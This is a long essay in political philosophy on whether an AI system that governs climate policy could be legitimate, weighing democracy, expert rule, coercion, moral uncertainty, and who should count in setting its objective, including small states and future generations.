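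Defenders of democracy can also argue that it produces better decisions. People may know better than experts what is good for them, and experts may have biases that disadvantage some groups. Large electorates may also be good at finding right answers, according to the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. If each voter has an independent 55% chance of picking the better of two options, a majority vote among 101 people picks it about 84% of the time, and a vote among 1,001 people does so more than 99.9% of the time.

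The theorem depends on strong assumptions, though. If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the 1,001 almost always choose the worse option. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, and voters who follow the same media do not. Weaker versions relax these assumptions, but Steingrüber and Baum point out that a panel of experts could appeal to the theorem too. It also presupposes a correct answer. There is a correct answer about which sea wall will hold, but many people doubt that there is one about what η should be, and that doubt is part of why a vote is attractive.

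### Coercion when there is one atmosphere

Steingrüber and Baum distinguish coercion from authority. Someone with authority can give people new reasons to act by instructing them, as a teacher can with pupils. Someone with coercive power can stop people from doing what they want, as a self-driving car does when it won't exceed a speed limit, even though it gives its passenger no order. They consider coercion the more pressing problem with AI, since authority becomes an issue only when a system issues commands or makes claims on people. A climate-governing AI would probably raise both issues, by telling a government to halve its emissions and by disconnecting its coal plants if the government didn't comply.

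The people who wrote the objective would be coercing others through the AI. Steingrüber and Baum compare this to an abusive partner who limits what someone can do with their bank account. The partner imposes the restriction, even though it works through a bank.

Whether a restriction amounts to coercion depends on the alternatives. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, the user can switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher, and is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. That changes if the assistant becomes the only practical way to shop. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that defenders of expert rule can avoid the charge of coercion by ensuring that people can always choose among several AIs with different values.

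This remedy mostly fails for the climate. Suppose ten blocs of countries each emit 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each may choose its own climate AI. If one bloc picks a system that halves its emissions, the world total falls only from 40 billion tonnes to 38 billion. That bloc pays for the whole cut, but the other nine still largely determine its climate. A bloc that switched to a laxer system would pass most of the extra damage on to the others. Whichever systems they chose, all ten would share one global temperature, even if one of the systems used solar geoengineering to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

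Countries could still use different systems for choices that mostly affect their own territory, such as whether to replace coal with wind or nuclear power, or which bank of a river to protect. A designer who wanted to limit coercion could leave those choices to local systems and let the global system set only the total emissions limit and each country's share of it. But governments find those two decisions the hardest to agree on.

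If coercive power is the power to restrict what people are free to do, a farmer whose well has dried up can say that high emitters have used it on her. A sceptic might reply that only the enforced rules coerce anyone, since a drought is not a threat or an order. On the broader definition, though, governments already coerce people abroad through the atmosphere, without having asked them. Keeping AI out of climate policy would leave that coercion in place, so the democratic argument applies to present arrangements as much as to a future AI.

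### Moral disagreement and rules for living with it

If everyone knew that the right value of η was 1.5, a government could justify its policy by pointing to that fact, but people disagree about the value. Steingrüber and Baum describe people as uncertain about what is right, whether moral truths exist, whether they are the same for everybody and how anyone could discover them. This leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap, which democrats hope to fill with a political procedure.

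Someone this uncertain about morality might also doubt that coercion needs a justification. The best reply is that people are more certain of some moral claims than of others. Economists who disagree about the discount rate would probably still agree that nobody should cut off a town's electricity without a good reason.

A more serious objection is that there are rules for acting under moral uncertainty. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend one called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". It scores each option under each moral theory, multiplies the score by the theory's probability of being right, and picks the option with the highest total. With invented scores:

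| Policy | Score if all generations count equally | Score if people alive now come first |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cuts | 10 | 0 |
| Slow cuts | 0 | 6 |

Someone who gives the first theory a 30% chance and the second a 70% chance scores fast cuts at 3 and slow cuts at 4.2, and so chooses slow cuts. An expert panel could apply this rule without claiming to know which theory is true, so if the rule works, experts can justify coercion after all.

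But the result depends on how the scores of the two theories compare. If a loss to future people counts for twice as much on the first theory's scale as it does in the table, that theory's score for fast cuts becomes 20, and fast cuts win by 6 to 4.2. Neither theory provides a conversion rate between the two scales. Under minimax regret, fast cuts win even with the original scores, because they fall at most 6 points short of the best option, while slow cuts fall up to 10 short. Whoever sets the probabilities, the conversion rate and the decision rule therefore decides the policy in effect.

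Steingrüber and Baum say that democrats must either attack such rules or show that the rules provide the wrong kind of justification. The second reply looks better. If a miner loses her job because a panel gave 70% to a theory she rejects, she learns why the panel thought its decision reasonable but not why it had the right to decide.

### What a vote can justify

Giving people a say democratically requires rules about who votes, how to count the votes and what makes a discussion fair, and those rules contain moral assumptions that some people reject. If a vote must justify the rules, that vote needs rules too, and so on. Seth Baum's example of men voting on women's suffrage raises the same problem about whose views count.

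Expert rule faces the same regress, since somebody has to appoint the experts. The regress is therefore no reason to prefer experts, though it does show that no procedure can establish its own legitimacy. Defenders of democracy might add that people who lose under equal votes have less to complain about than people who had no vote. That is plausible, but it is also a moral claim, and Steingrüber and Baum would presumably want an argument for it.

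Their other objection is that people who disagree deeply may agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", which is too thin to guide a system. This is especially awkward for climate policy. Under the 1992 framework convention, nearly every government has accepted the aim of preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Before an AI could use that aim to set an emissions limit, someone would have to supply a temperature, a discount rate and a division of the costs, and the agreement wouldn't justify any of these. The Antalya draft left out fossil fuels, which made it thin in the same way, and it still failed.

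Majority voting gives definite answers where consensus does not. But if 60% of the world's voters chose one value for η, the system would apply a standard that the other 40% reject. They haven't agreed to that standard, so only the fairness of the vote can justify it to them. That justification works best for people who can expect to win other votes. Tuvalu has about 10,000 of the world's more than 8 billion people, and the next election can't reverse a policy that submerges it.

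### Why expertise is not enough

*Epistocracy* is rule by those judged to know best. Its defenders can point out that voters often know little about climate science or economics. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund replies to experts who expect to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His point is that expertise alone does not give someone the right to decide for others. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient should stop smoking has no right to lock the patient in a room without cigarettes.

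It isn't even clear who the experts on the value parameters are. Drupp and colleagues surveyed specialists who disagreed about the discount rate and the reasons for it. An epistocracy would need a method for combining their answers, and choosing that method would raise the questions about fair procedure that expert rule was supposed to avoid.

Training methods do not solve this problem either. Developers can crowdsource moral judgements, use people's ratings of a model's answers to adjust it (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or train it on a written list of principles (constitutional AI). Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of the three makes a model's controversial outputs politically legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that this criticism misunderstands the methods, which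 put values into a system after somebody has chosen them. Either the public or a panel of experts could choose those values. The two positions differ less than it seems, since both imply that a climate AI trained on a million people's ratings would not be legitimate merely because so many took part. Its legitimacy would also depend on who picked the people, wrote the questions and combined the answers.

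Steingrüber and Baum ultimately favour mixing the two approaches, at least for some uses. They split the choice of values into three jobs: identifying the relevant considerations, judging how much each one matters, and combining them into a verdict. The public could do some of these jobs and experts the others, or both could share one. For a climate objective, citizens might list the losses they care about, and experts might add any the citizens had missed, such as harm to ocean life from acidification. Steingrüber and Baum also suggest letting experts veto considerations. That is riskier, because a panel that could reject attachment to a homeland as irrational would control much of the result.

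### Gabriel and Keeling on fair processes

One way around limited agreement is not to require that people share the same values. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose that AI systems should follow principles produced by fair processes. They reject two common targets for AI developers, namely doing what people intend and being helpful, honest and harmless, because both are too incomplete to guide a system that affects many parties. Neither target gives enough weight to the need to justify what a system does to the people it affects, who may hold quite different beliefs about what is valuable.

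An AI governing climate risk might do exactly what its operators intend and answer every question honestly, yet still ruin a herder who has never used it. Requiring the AI to be harmless doesn't settle how it should treat her, because every climate policy harms somebody. Under Gabriel and Keeling's approach, alignment means treating different people's claims fairly, and her claim counts even though she doesn't use the AI.

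One possible test of fairness comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know who they would be. People who could turn out to be either the banker or the subsistence farmer would be unlikely to accept Negishi weights, which count a dollar lost by either the same. They might still disagree about whether η should be 1 or 2, depending on how much risk they would take.

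A fair process can therefore rule out some objectives without selecting one. It also matters whether people actually go through the process or philosophers only imagine them doing so. If a panel works out in private what the farmer would have accepted, she has no more say than under an epistocracy. An imagined process may be a good check on a proposal, but it doesn't seem enough to authorise a system that would coerce her.

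### Emergency and short horizons

The case against waiting for a fair process goes back to the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. He argued that without a strong ruler, whom he called Leviathan, people would fall into a war of all against all. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh takes up the idea in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021). In *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*, Ritter (2022) summarises the challenge by saying that an authoritarian regime might be appropriate if human survival is at stake. Even people who find such a regime undesirable may have no choice but to accept it if warming threatens to bring on the war Hobbes feared.

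This argument has force, because a person who dies in a famine has lost every freedom that a vote could protect. Democracies are also known to handle slow problems badly. Suppose a levy costs each voter $100 a year for 20 years and then saves their successors $500 a year for a century. A politician facing re-election in four years can show voters only the cost. A 75-year-old who votes against the levy may understand her interests perfectly well, though Steingrüber and Baum mention the climate crisis among the cases in which people seem to vote against their own interests. The people who would gain are mostly too young to vote or not yet born, so the argument that democracies are short-sighted is partly made on their behalf.

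Many parliaments faced a milder version of this problem with monetary policy, because politicians liked low interest rates before elections. They gave central banks an inflation target and let them set rates independently, but kept the power to change the target. This is a precedent for an AI delegate with a mandate, but not for an AI ruler. Even for a delegate, the precedent is imperfect, because governments agree much more easily on an inflation rate than on who should pay for emissions cuts.

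Emergency powers are also meant for short emergencies. A Roman dictator normally held office for at most six months. Climate policy has no such end date, and JUSTICE's simulations run to 2300. A system that held power until the danger had passed could outlast any government that exists today.

### Raz and the service of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's defence of authority requires neither an emergency nor a vote. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the other person would do better at acting on reasons that already apply to them by following instructions than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a captain entering an unfamiliar harbour wants to keep the ship off the rocks. The local pilot knows the channel, so the captain does best to follow the pilot's instructions without weighing each one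 against a hunch.

This account seems to fit climate policy. Most governments have reason to limit warming, and many would cut emissions further if they could count on others to do the same. An AI that assigned each country a cut could help them all do what they already have reason to do. Under this account, its authority would not depend on its being elected or liked.

It is hard to establish what those reasons are. Everyone agrees that ships should stay off the rocks, but an oil exporter and a low-lying island may have quite different reasons when it comes to emissions. The AI might have authority over the island and none over the exporter, although it could protect the island only if both obeyed. Checking whether a country would do better by obeying also requires knowing how much it owes to foreigners and future people, which is what the dispute over η and δ is about. Pilots also have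 records of past voyages, but nobody can inspect the results of a 100-year climate policy before adopting it.

Raz later added the condition that deciding the matter correctly must be more important than deciding it for oneself. This seems true of forecasting a storm surge, but much less obviously true of deciding whether a community should give up its land. Even where a person would be wise to obey, others may have no right to force them, which is Estlund's point about the boss again. Raz's account therefore best supports an AI with narrow technical tasks, such as closing a flood barrier or balancing a grid, where people agree on the aim and can check the results.

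### Danaher on rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law and technology, built on Estlund's argument. "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He worries that such government might produce better results while leaving people less and less able to take part in public decisions or understand them. The better results would give officials a good reason to rely on it. If legitimacy requires participation and understanding, such government would become less legitimate as its performance improved.

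This adds to the democratic argument because it applies even after a fair vote. Citizens could approve a two-line objective, but if nobody could explain why the system then closed their port, they could not tell whether the closure served that objective.

Danaher considers two responses and doubts that either will succeed. People could resist algocracy by keeping algorithms out of such decisions, but they would lose the benefits, which in climate policy might include lives saved. Or they could accommodate it by having humans review the outputs or by helping people keep up. Clerks in the Polish employment system question almost nothing, which suggests how weak human review can become. But Danaher's pessimism may be too general. A council could check the river town's model for itself, and a simpler system that people can follow may be worth some loss of accuracy.

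### Coeckelbergh's green Leviathan

Coeckelbergh opens his book with a story about where the emergency argument could lead. As Ritter retells it, a man whom some would call an eco-terrorist leaves prison after 20 years and finds that his side has won. Humanity and nature are safe, and the world is green and beautiful. But it is also one large prison, because smart technologies control and manipulate everybody's behaviour to prevent a catastrophe.

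Coeckelbergh (2023), in *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, compares the AI in such a world to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who argues that the Church should relieve people of the burden of free will. Coeckelbergh admits that the scenario is science fiction, but uses it to show a dilemma that already exists. If people do as they like, the climate gets worse. A government can forbid harmful choices, which reduces *negative freedom*, the absence of interference. Or it can use AI to *nudge* people, for example by making meat-free meals easier to choose. Nudging leaves every option open but bypasses people's reasoning, and so undermines *positive freedom*, or self-mastery.

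He thinks some of both is probably necessary, and looks for a solution in a broader idea of freedom. Following the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, he measures freedom by what people are able to do, such as live a long life, live with others and take part in politics. By this measure, a flood can destroy freedom just as a police force can, so limits on emissions may protect it. But an AI ruler that kept everyone safe and fed would still take away people's ability to take part in politics. This is a good answer to the claim that people would lose nothing important if a benevolent machine ruled them.

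It helps less in deciding how much of one kind of freedom to give up for another. Isaiah Berlin, whose distinction between negative and positive freedom Coeckelbergh uses, warned that rulers could invoke positive freedom to force people to become what the rulers thought they should be. A green Leviathan could also claim to be expanding its subjects' capabilities. To protect against this democratically, Coeckelbergh holds that citizens and their representatives should have a say, though he considers scientific expertise indispensable. He also asks whether using AI for the climate might be a "neo-colonial hobby" in places where people have more urgent problems, such as malaria or a lack of clean water.

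*Climate change and the political pathways of AI* (Coeckelbergh and Sætra, 2023) describes the choice as a dilemma between technocracy, or government by technical experts, and democracy. AI complicates the dilemma by raising the questions of what role human experts would keep alongside machines and at what level of government people should deal with the climate and AI. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a Norwegian political theorist, told the podcast Pondering AI that democracies always contain some technocracy but should be wary of going "all out". This view fits the central-bank model better than it fits pure technocracy or pure democracy.

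Horyna's (2025) review of the Czech edition, *Zelený Leviathan aneb Poetika politické svobody*, is more critical. He accuses Coeckelbergh of largely leaving out corporate capitalism, which he considers the strongest paternalist force in the world today. Horyna says that corporations know what is best for themselves and rule you in the name of that, rather than claiming, as paternalists usually do, to know and serve your good. He also complains that Coeckelbergh keeps setting up two extremes and then offering a "third way", as if there were no other options, and that calling freedom "relational" means little when everything is related to everything else in some way.

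The complaint about capitalism is a little harsh on Coeckelbergh's work as a whole. In *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, he discusses the power of those who own AI and data, and predicts a possible struggle between people who profit from climate change and a "climate proletariat" that suffers from it. But Horyna identifies a danger that the image of a green dictator can hide. A company running the world's climate AI might not want to save anybody, and it could favour its customers through the choice of η without giving any orders.

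Ritter, who mostly admires the book, asks whether strong and democratic global institutions are politically possible at all. That problem is serious for Coeckelbergh and anyone else who wants the world's people to choose an AI's objective. It is at least as serious for defenders of a green Leviathan, because the machine would have to get its power from somewhere. If states gave it power by treaty, its legitimacy would rest on their consent, and they would need a far more ambitious agreement than the one that failed in Antalya. They might reach one, since rivals sometimes accept an arbiter when they can't accept each other's terms, but people living under dictatorships would have had no say in it. If somebody seized that power instead, other states would have strong reasons to resist, and the conflict could lead to war, which the Leviathan was meant to prevent.

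## Who counts: persons, states, the most affected and future generations

If the world's people, rather than their governments, voted on the objective of a climate-governing AI, someone would first have to decide who could vote, whether the vote of a person whose country may flood would count the same as everyone else's, and whether anyone would vote on behalf of people who will be born in 2150.

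### The boundary problem

A public can't vote on who belongs to it, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, uses the example of the Good Friday Agreement, the peace treaty for Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each held a referendum on it, but Great Britain did not. An old-style unionist might have wanted the whole United Kingdom to vote, or Northern Ireland alone, and an Irish nationalist would have regarded either electorate as rigged, though both could be committed democrats.

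Some theorists conclude that democracy cannot settle its own membership. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that nobody needs to vote on who is affected by a decision, because that depends on what people's interests are and what each policy would do to them, and both can be investigated. In climate policy, investigation only partly answers the question. Suppose a fisherman gets a fair price for his boat and a flat in a distant city. Whether he has lost anything important is partly a question of values, and whoever answers it decides whether he counts as affected and so gets a say.

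Arrhenius also points out that the regress stops once everybody is included. An AI governing climate risk would come close to that point, since its policies would affect everyone alive. But including everyone doesn't determine how much influence each person should have, or what to do about those who can't vote.

*Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) treats membership as only one of three things to settle, along with the *domain* (where and to whom decisions apply) and the *scope* (which issues a body may decide). Oxford City Council, for example, can decide on rubbish collection in Oxford but not on health services. If a council's decisions harm people in the next town, one remedy is to give them a vote, and another is to take the issue away from the council. A global emissions limit has to cover the whole world, so its domain is fixed, but it is still open which issues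 the AI that sets the limit may decide.

### Affected, or subject to enforcement

The best-known answer to the boundary problem is the *all-affected principle*, which the American political scientist Robert Dahl stated in 1970. It holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to take part in making it. Arrhenius asks only that they have some influence over it. He imagines American voters choosing where their government will test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from a test over the Nevada desert would kill Americans, while fallout from a test near the southern border would blow into Mexico. The voters choose the border in a referendum that breaks no rule of American democracy, but the people who will die had no vote. In an example closer to climate policy, he suggests that Icelanders should have no say in what schools in Waco, Texas, teach, but that they do have a stake in whether the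 teachers use hair spray that destroys the ozone layer.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle must cover everyone whom a decision *might* affect. Suppose a vote will decide whether to dam a valley. The farmers who could lose their land need a say even if the dam is then voted down, which arguably leaves them unaffected, because nobody knows the result before the vote. On this reading, almost everyone has a claim to take part in almost every large decision about emissions.

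The main rival is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say only to people on whom a body enforces its decisions. Miller prefers it in most cases, arguing that people with interests at stake are usually entitled to fair consideration but not to a part in the decision. Job applicants, for example, have a large stake in who gets the job but don't sit on the selection committee. People who live under enforced laws have a stronger claim, because those laws shape their lives and a vote gives them some protection against a government that could use the laws to dominate them.

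The two principles give different answers for climate policy as it works now, but nearly the same answer for a global AI:

| Decision | Who has a claim if being affected is enough | Who has a claim if only enforcement counts |
|---|---|---|
| One country decides to build coal plants | Everyone whom the extra warming could harm | People living in that country |
| A club of countries agrees on cuts and taxes imports from outsiders | Everyone, including the outsiders | People in the club, and arguably the outsiders who pay the tax |
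| A climate-governing AI enforces limits everywhere | Everyone | Everyone who lives under it |

The last row weakens one defence of a benevolent AI, which is that nobody needs a vote if the AI considers everyone's interests fairly. Its builders might cite the job applicants in support. The defence may work for an AI that only advises, but it fails for one that enforces its decisions, because on Miller's account being subject to decisions normally gives people a claim to take part in making them.

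Goodin now argues that both principles call for electorates that cross borders. In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he explains that it once made sense for neighbours to vote together because they dealt with one another most often and most deeply. But states now affect people far away, and some of their laws, such as those against terrorism or counterfeiting, apply to foreigners abroad. Miller is not persuaded by the legal part of the argument, because he thinks a foreign law that hardly anyone will ever come up against doesn't shape people's lives in the way that justifies a vote.

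I find the enforcement test too narrow for present arrangements, partly because of another of Arrhenius's examples. Swedish law doesn't bind the Danes, but they would like a say in how Sweden maintains the nuclear plants across the water from Copenhagen. Islanders are in much the same position with foreign coal plants, though coal plants do damage even when they work properly.

### Could the whole world be one electorate?

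Miller doubts that including more people is enough to make an electorate more democratic. Its members also need a roughly equal chance of influencing decisions. This works best when the group is stable, votes on many subjects and has overlapping interests, so that the same people don't lose every time.

A world electorate for climate policy does badly on this test. Suppose 60% of voters live in places that would benefit from another decade of cheap fossil fuel. The other 40% could lose successive votes on the emissions limit, on paying for sea walls, and on when to review both. Narrowing the AI's scope reduces how much it can coerce people but makes this problem worse, because the minority has no other issues on which it could win.

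Miller's other requirement is solidarity. People obey laws they voted against partly because they expect their opponents to do the same, and majorities often hold back from policies that would badly hurt fellow citizens. Sharman (2025), in *Recognising differentiated affectedness within a global demos*, reports related concerns from Miller, Dahl and others that discussion among billions of people may be too diluted to achieve anything, and that trust and shared understanding may fade at that scale. Miller concludes that some international rules can be legitimate because states negotiated them, even if no electorate controls them directly.

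These are good reasons to expect a world vote to work poorly, but not to give up on the idea. In *No global demos, no global democracy?*, Valentini (2014) examines four versions of the argument that global democracy is impossible without a global people, and finds that none succeeds. The lack of solidarity is also a problem for the alternatives. If Norwegians would refuse to obey an emissions limit because Indian voters had outvoted them, they would probably also refuse to obey the same limit set by an AI.

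### Tuvalu and India

Treaties between states count governments, and a world vote would count people. The difference is easiest to see with Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state of about 10,000 people, and India, which has about 1.45 billion. Taking 200 states and a world population of 8.2 billion, the shares are:

| Rule | Tuvalu's share of the vote | India's share |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 0.5% | 0.5% |
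| One vote per person | 0.0001% | 18% |
| One vote per person, with each Tuvaluan's counted 100 times | 0.01% | 18% |

If each state has one vote, a Tuvaluan has 145,000 times as much voting weight as an Indian. Defenders of this rule can say that it stops large countries from deciding the fate of small ones. But an Indian fisherman in the Ganges delta would have no more weight than any other Indian, even if his house will flood as soon as any in Tuvalu, and he would depend on the Indian government to represent him. Sharman cites research on the climate loss and damage talks that found a focus on vulnerable countries can overlook vulnerable people, including the poor in rich countries.

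Giving each person one vote treats the fisherman and the Tuvaluan alike but leaves Tuvalu with practically no influence. Counting each Tuvaluan's vote 100 times because Tuvaluans have so much at stake barely changes that. Each vote would have to count 145,000 times for Tuvalu to match India.

Governments tend to want influence for governments, and at the UN in September 2026 developing countries demanded a larger role in writing the rules for AI. The demand concerned AI in general, not a system to run climate policy. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the main debate, up from five in 2022. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries must not merely use technology designed elsewhere or receive standards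 they had too little part in shaping. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, said that badly governed AI could leave them dependent on other people's technologies and rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres compared AI with climate change and said developing nations should have an equal voice on both. US President Donald Trump told the UN that the dangers of both were vastly overblown.

"An equal voice" could mean equality between states or between people. Developing countries would have a majority either way, because they have most of the world's states and most of its population. But the companies that build the most capable AI systems are mostly in the United States and China, and they make many design choices before diplomats see the product. A vote on AI standards is also less useful to a government that has nobody who can check whether a system meets them, just as the open code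 for JUSTICE was less useful to a government without modellers.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

Giving every state or every person an equal say ignores how much each has to lose. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if people's claim to take part rests on their interests, and some have far more at stake than others, it is not obvious that their rights should be equal. Sharman, a legal researcher at the University of Eastern Finland, uses this idea to argue for reforming the UN climate process. She argues that people should have influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them.

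Under equal votes, a majority with little at stake can repeatedly override a minority with everything at stake. She thinks this is more likely across the world than within one country, because people feel less solidarity with strangers abroad. She draws on the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who argue that influence in proportion to stakes respects people's different circumstances, gives them more control over what matters most in their own lives, and tends to produce outcomes more people can accept. Local government already works partly this way. A town decides about its own park, although visitors use it too, because the residents have the most at stake.

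Her other reason is that formal equality does not change who holds informal power. By 2023 the UN climate secretariat had admitted more than 3,800 non-governmental organisations as observers, which may attend meetings and speak at some but do not make the decisions. More than two-thirds came from the Global North, and the business group had four times as many members as the Indigenous peoples' group. Small organisations from poorer countries often report trouble with money and visas. About 85,000 people reportedly attended the 2023 conference in Dubai, and at an event that size, admission gives an organisation little influence if no speaking slots are left.

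Highly affected groups have nevertheless gained formal recognition in the climate process. The process at first recognised only two observer groups, one for environmental organisations and one for business, but now recognises nine. It recognised Indigenous peoples' organisations in 2001 and groups for women and for young people in 2011. Recognised groups, however small, get access to formal sessions and guaranteed time to speak.

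Indigenous organisations have gained the most. They presented themselves as holders of rights and knowledge, not just victims, and pointed out that both warming and projects meant to reduce emissions could harm them. Governments agreed in 2015 to set up a platform for Indigenous and local knowledge, and in 2018 gave it a working group in which Indigenous representatives hold half the seats. Gender has been a standing agenda item since 2012, and the conference presidency has had a youth champion since 2023. Farmers and trade unions have gained little beyond recognition.

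Sharman treats these changes as signs that her principle is already at work, but acknowledges their limits. Migrants, displaced people, the elderly and the urban poor have no recognised group of their own. The groups that succeeded needed contacts and money, and their success further disadvantaged others. Critics suspect that some of the new roles are meant only to make the process look fair while the same states and companies keep control.

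The harder problem is measuring how affected people are. The political theorist David Held, whose scale Sharman discusses, classes threats to life as strong effects, lost economic, cultural or political opportunities as moderate, and obstacles to self-expression as weak. A family that loses its ancestral graves to the sea but moves safely to a good job in a city might count as weakly or moderately affected, though the family might call the loss the worst thing that ever happened to them. Sharman thinks science can estimate the chance of a flood but can't put an objective value on a loss like that. Sharman also thinks experts who pick the criteria may build in the outlook of those already in power.

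She therefore wants people to be able to make the case for themselves. Who is most affected also depends on the subject, since money for flood damage matters most to flood victims and plans for closing mines matter most to miners. So she treats proportionality as an ideal that institutions should keep working towards. They would take expert advice, stay open to groups that come forward later, and revise their arrangements.

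That seems sensible for deciding who gets to speak at a conference, but it is much less help in building an AI that has to combine people's views, because the system would need a numerical weight for each group. That weight would be another value parameter, and people would have a strong reason to exaggerate their losses to raise it. Sharman's principle also counts harm from climate policy, so it needn't favour the victims of warming. An oil exporter could argue that ending oil sales within ten years threatens its survival as much as the sea threatens Tuvalu's. Sharman leaves open whether the principle should apply differently to speaking time and to votes.

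### Weights, vetoes and rights

Weights do make a difference for large groups. If 500 million people lived on threatened coasts, one vote each would give them about 6% of the world's vote, and ten votes each would give them 39%, which could change a close result. No plausible weight would let 10,000 people change a close result, and a weight large enough to do so would let them dictate policy to everyone else.

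A veto works whatever the size of the group, and the all-affected principle has an ancestor in Roman law that gave people something like one. *The All-Affected Principle and Climate Change* (2024) traces the principle to a law of 531 on guardians who shared responsibility for a ward. All of them had to agree before a court could end the arrangement, on the grounds that what touches all alike must have the approval of all. Medieval lawyers who applied the idea more widely found that an absent party, on crusade for instance, could hold up a case indefinitely. The English jurist Bracton settled for a weaker rule, under which everyone affected had to receive a summons and could be heard, but their agreement wasn't required.

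A veto over world climate policy would have the same problem as the Roman rule. At Antalya, for example, a few countries blocked any mention of fossil fuels. A veto would also do little for Tuvalu. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and a proposal would cut that to 30 billion. If Tuvalu vetoes it for being too weak, emissions stay at 40 billion. A veto protects those who prefer the status quo, which at present suits oil exporters better than islands.

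A voice without a veto may not be enough either. *The All-Affected Principle and Climate Change* ends with the 2022 floods in Pakistan, which produces less than 1% of the world's emissions, and acknowledges that the lack of a veto is a growing concern.

Rights look more promising than either for small groups, because they would limit what any policy may do to Tuvaluans rather than give them more influence over the policy. *Defining the demos* (2012) similarly shifts attention from who decides to what a decision may do. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* uses marriage as an example. Other people may care whom someone marries, but that doesn't entitle them to a vote. People have a claim to make some choices for themselves, within limits set by what they owe to others.

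In an AI's objective, a right would work as a constraint. The system would discard every policy that violates it, however much money that policy would save, and choose among the rest. The wording of the right can greatly change the cost of meeting it. Suppose the emissions cuts needed to keep Tuvalu's islands above water would cost the world an extra $1 trillion, or $100 million for each resident, while raising the land would cost $2 billion, or $200,000 each. A right to a particular sea level would require the emissions cuts, while a right to a habitable homeland would allow raising the land instead.

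Rights can also clash, since people in India without reliable electricity might claim a right to cheap power. And if the islands will flood whatever anyone does, no policy satisfies the constraint. The AI would then need a fallback, and a treaty that lets islanders move abroad doesn't make up for losing the ability to stay. Somebody also has to write the list of rights, and I think one vote per state is easier to defend for that than for setting the yearly emissions limit, because small states most need an equal vote when others are deciding what may never be done to them.

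### Should past emitters have less say?

Many people feel that the countries that caused most of the warming shouldn't have an equal say in what to do about it. *The All-Affected Principle and Climate Change* makes that feeling more precise by treating the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions as common property. It sets the total budget at an estimated 820 billion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels between 1880 and 2050, of which people had used just over 400 billion by 2010. If every person has a moral right to a fair share, rich countries have taken much more than theirs. Between 1870 and 2015, the United States produced 26% of emissions from fossil fuels and cement, the European Union 23%, China 13% and India 3%.

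The chapter uses these figures to argue that poorer countries have a right to a hearing and to compensation. It doesn't argue that anyone should lose a vote, and taking votes away would be hard to justify. Most of the people who burned the coal are dead, a poor American born in 2005 didn't choose any of it, and debtors normally keep their votes. An AI can also account for past emissions in its objective, by giving countries with large historical emissions a smaller share of the remaining carbon budget or a larger share of the bill.

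The case for limiting what past emitters may decide about their own debts is better. Judges don't hear cases in which they have a financial interest, and a country that owes compensation has an interest in setting the amount low. But the countries owed compensation also have an interest in setting it high, and if both sides stood aside, hardly anybody would be left to decide. An arbitration panel with members chosen by each side therefore seems more workable than taking away votes.

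### People who do not exist yet

Future people will live with the results of climate policy for longer than anyone who votes on it. Arrhenius notes that they will probably be as politically competent as people today, but they don't exist yet. An AI's objective can still include their interests, and the discount rate already determines how much weight those interests get. But including them doesn't give future people anyone to argue for them when the rate is chosen.

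*The All-Affected Principle and Climate Change* suggests several kinds of proxy for future people. A parliament could appoint an ombudsperson, courts could appoint guardians like those who speak for children in legal cases, and trustees could hold the remaining carbon budget and limit how much of it is released at once. Some countries have tried weaker versions. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't block their decisions. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term, which shows how much these posts depend on the support of current politicians.

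Future generations pose the opposite problem to Tuvalu because there could be so many of them. If births continued at about 130 million a year, roughly 36 billion people would be born by 2300. With one vote for each of them, their proxies would hold about 81% of the total and could outvote everyone alive. The living would also pay for the early emissions cuts, and the people the proxies represent could never tell them they had got it wrong. Giving the proxies a fixed minority of seats, or the power to delay a decision and force a public explanation, would give future people a voice without giving control to whoever appoints the proxies.

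A more puzzling objection is that climate policy changes who will exist. Fast emissions cuts would change where people work and live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, the world's population might include none of the people who would have been born under slow cuts. Suppose a woman born in 2200 after slow cuts lives with constant floods. Fast cuts would not have made her life better, because she would never have been born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made it famous.

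This makes it unclear whom a proxy represents. If it represents everyone who might exist, the group is endless and its members' interests conflict, since each needs the policy that leads to their own birth. I think a proxy can avoid most of the difficulty by representing whoever is in a given position rather than a list of individuals. Somebody will be living in Dhaka in 2200, and whoever it is will need drinking water. An engineer who builds a school that will collapse in 30 years wrongs the pupils, even though none of them has been born and nobody knows who they will be.

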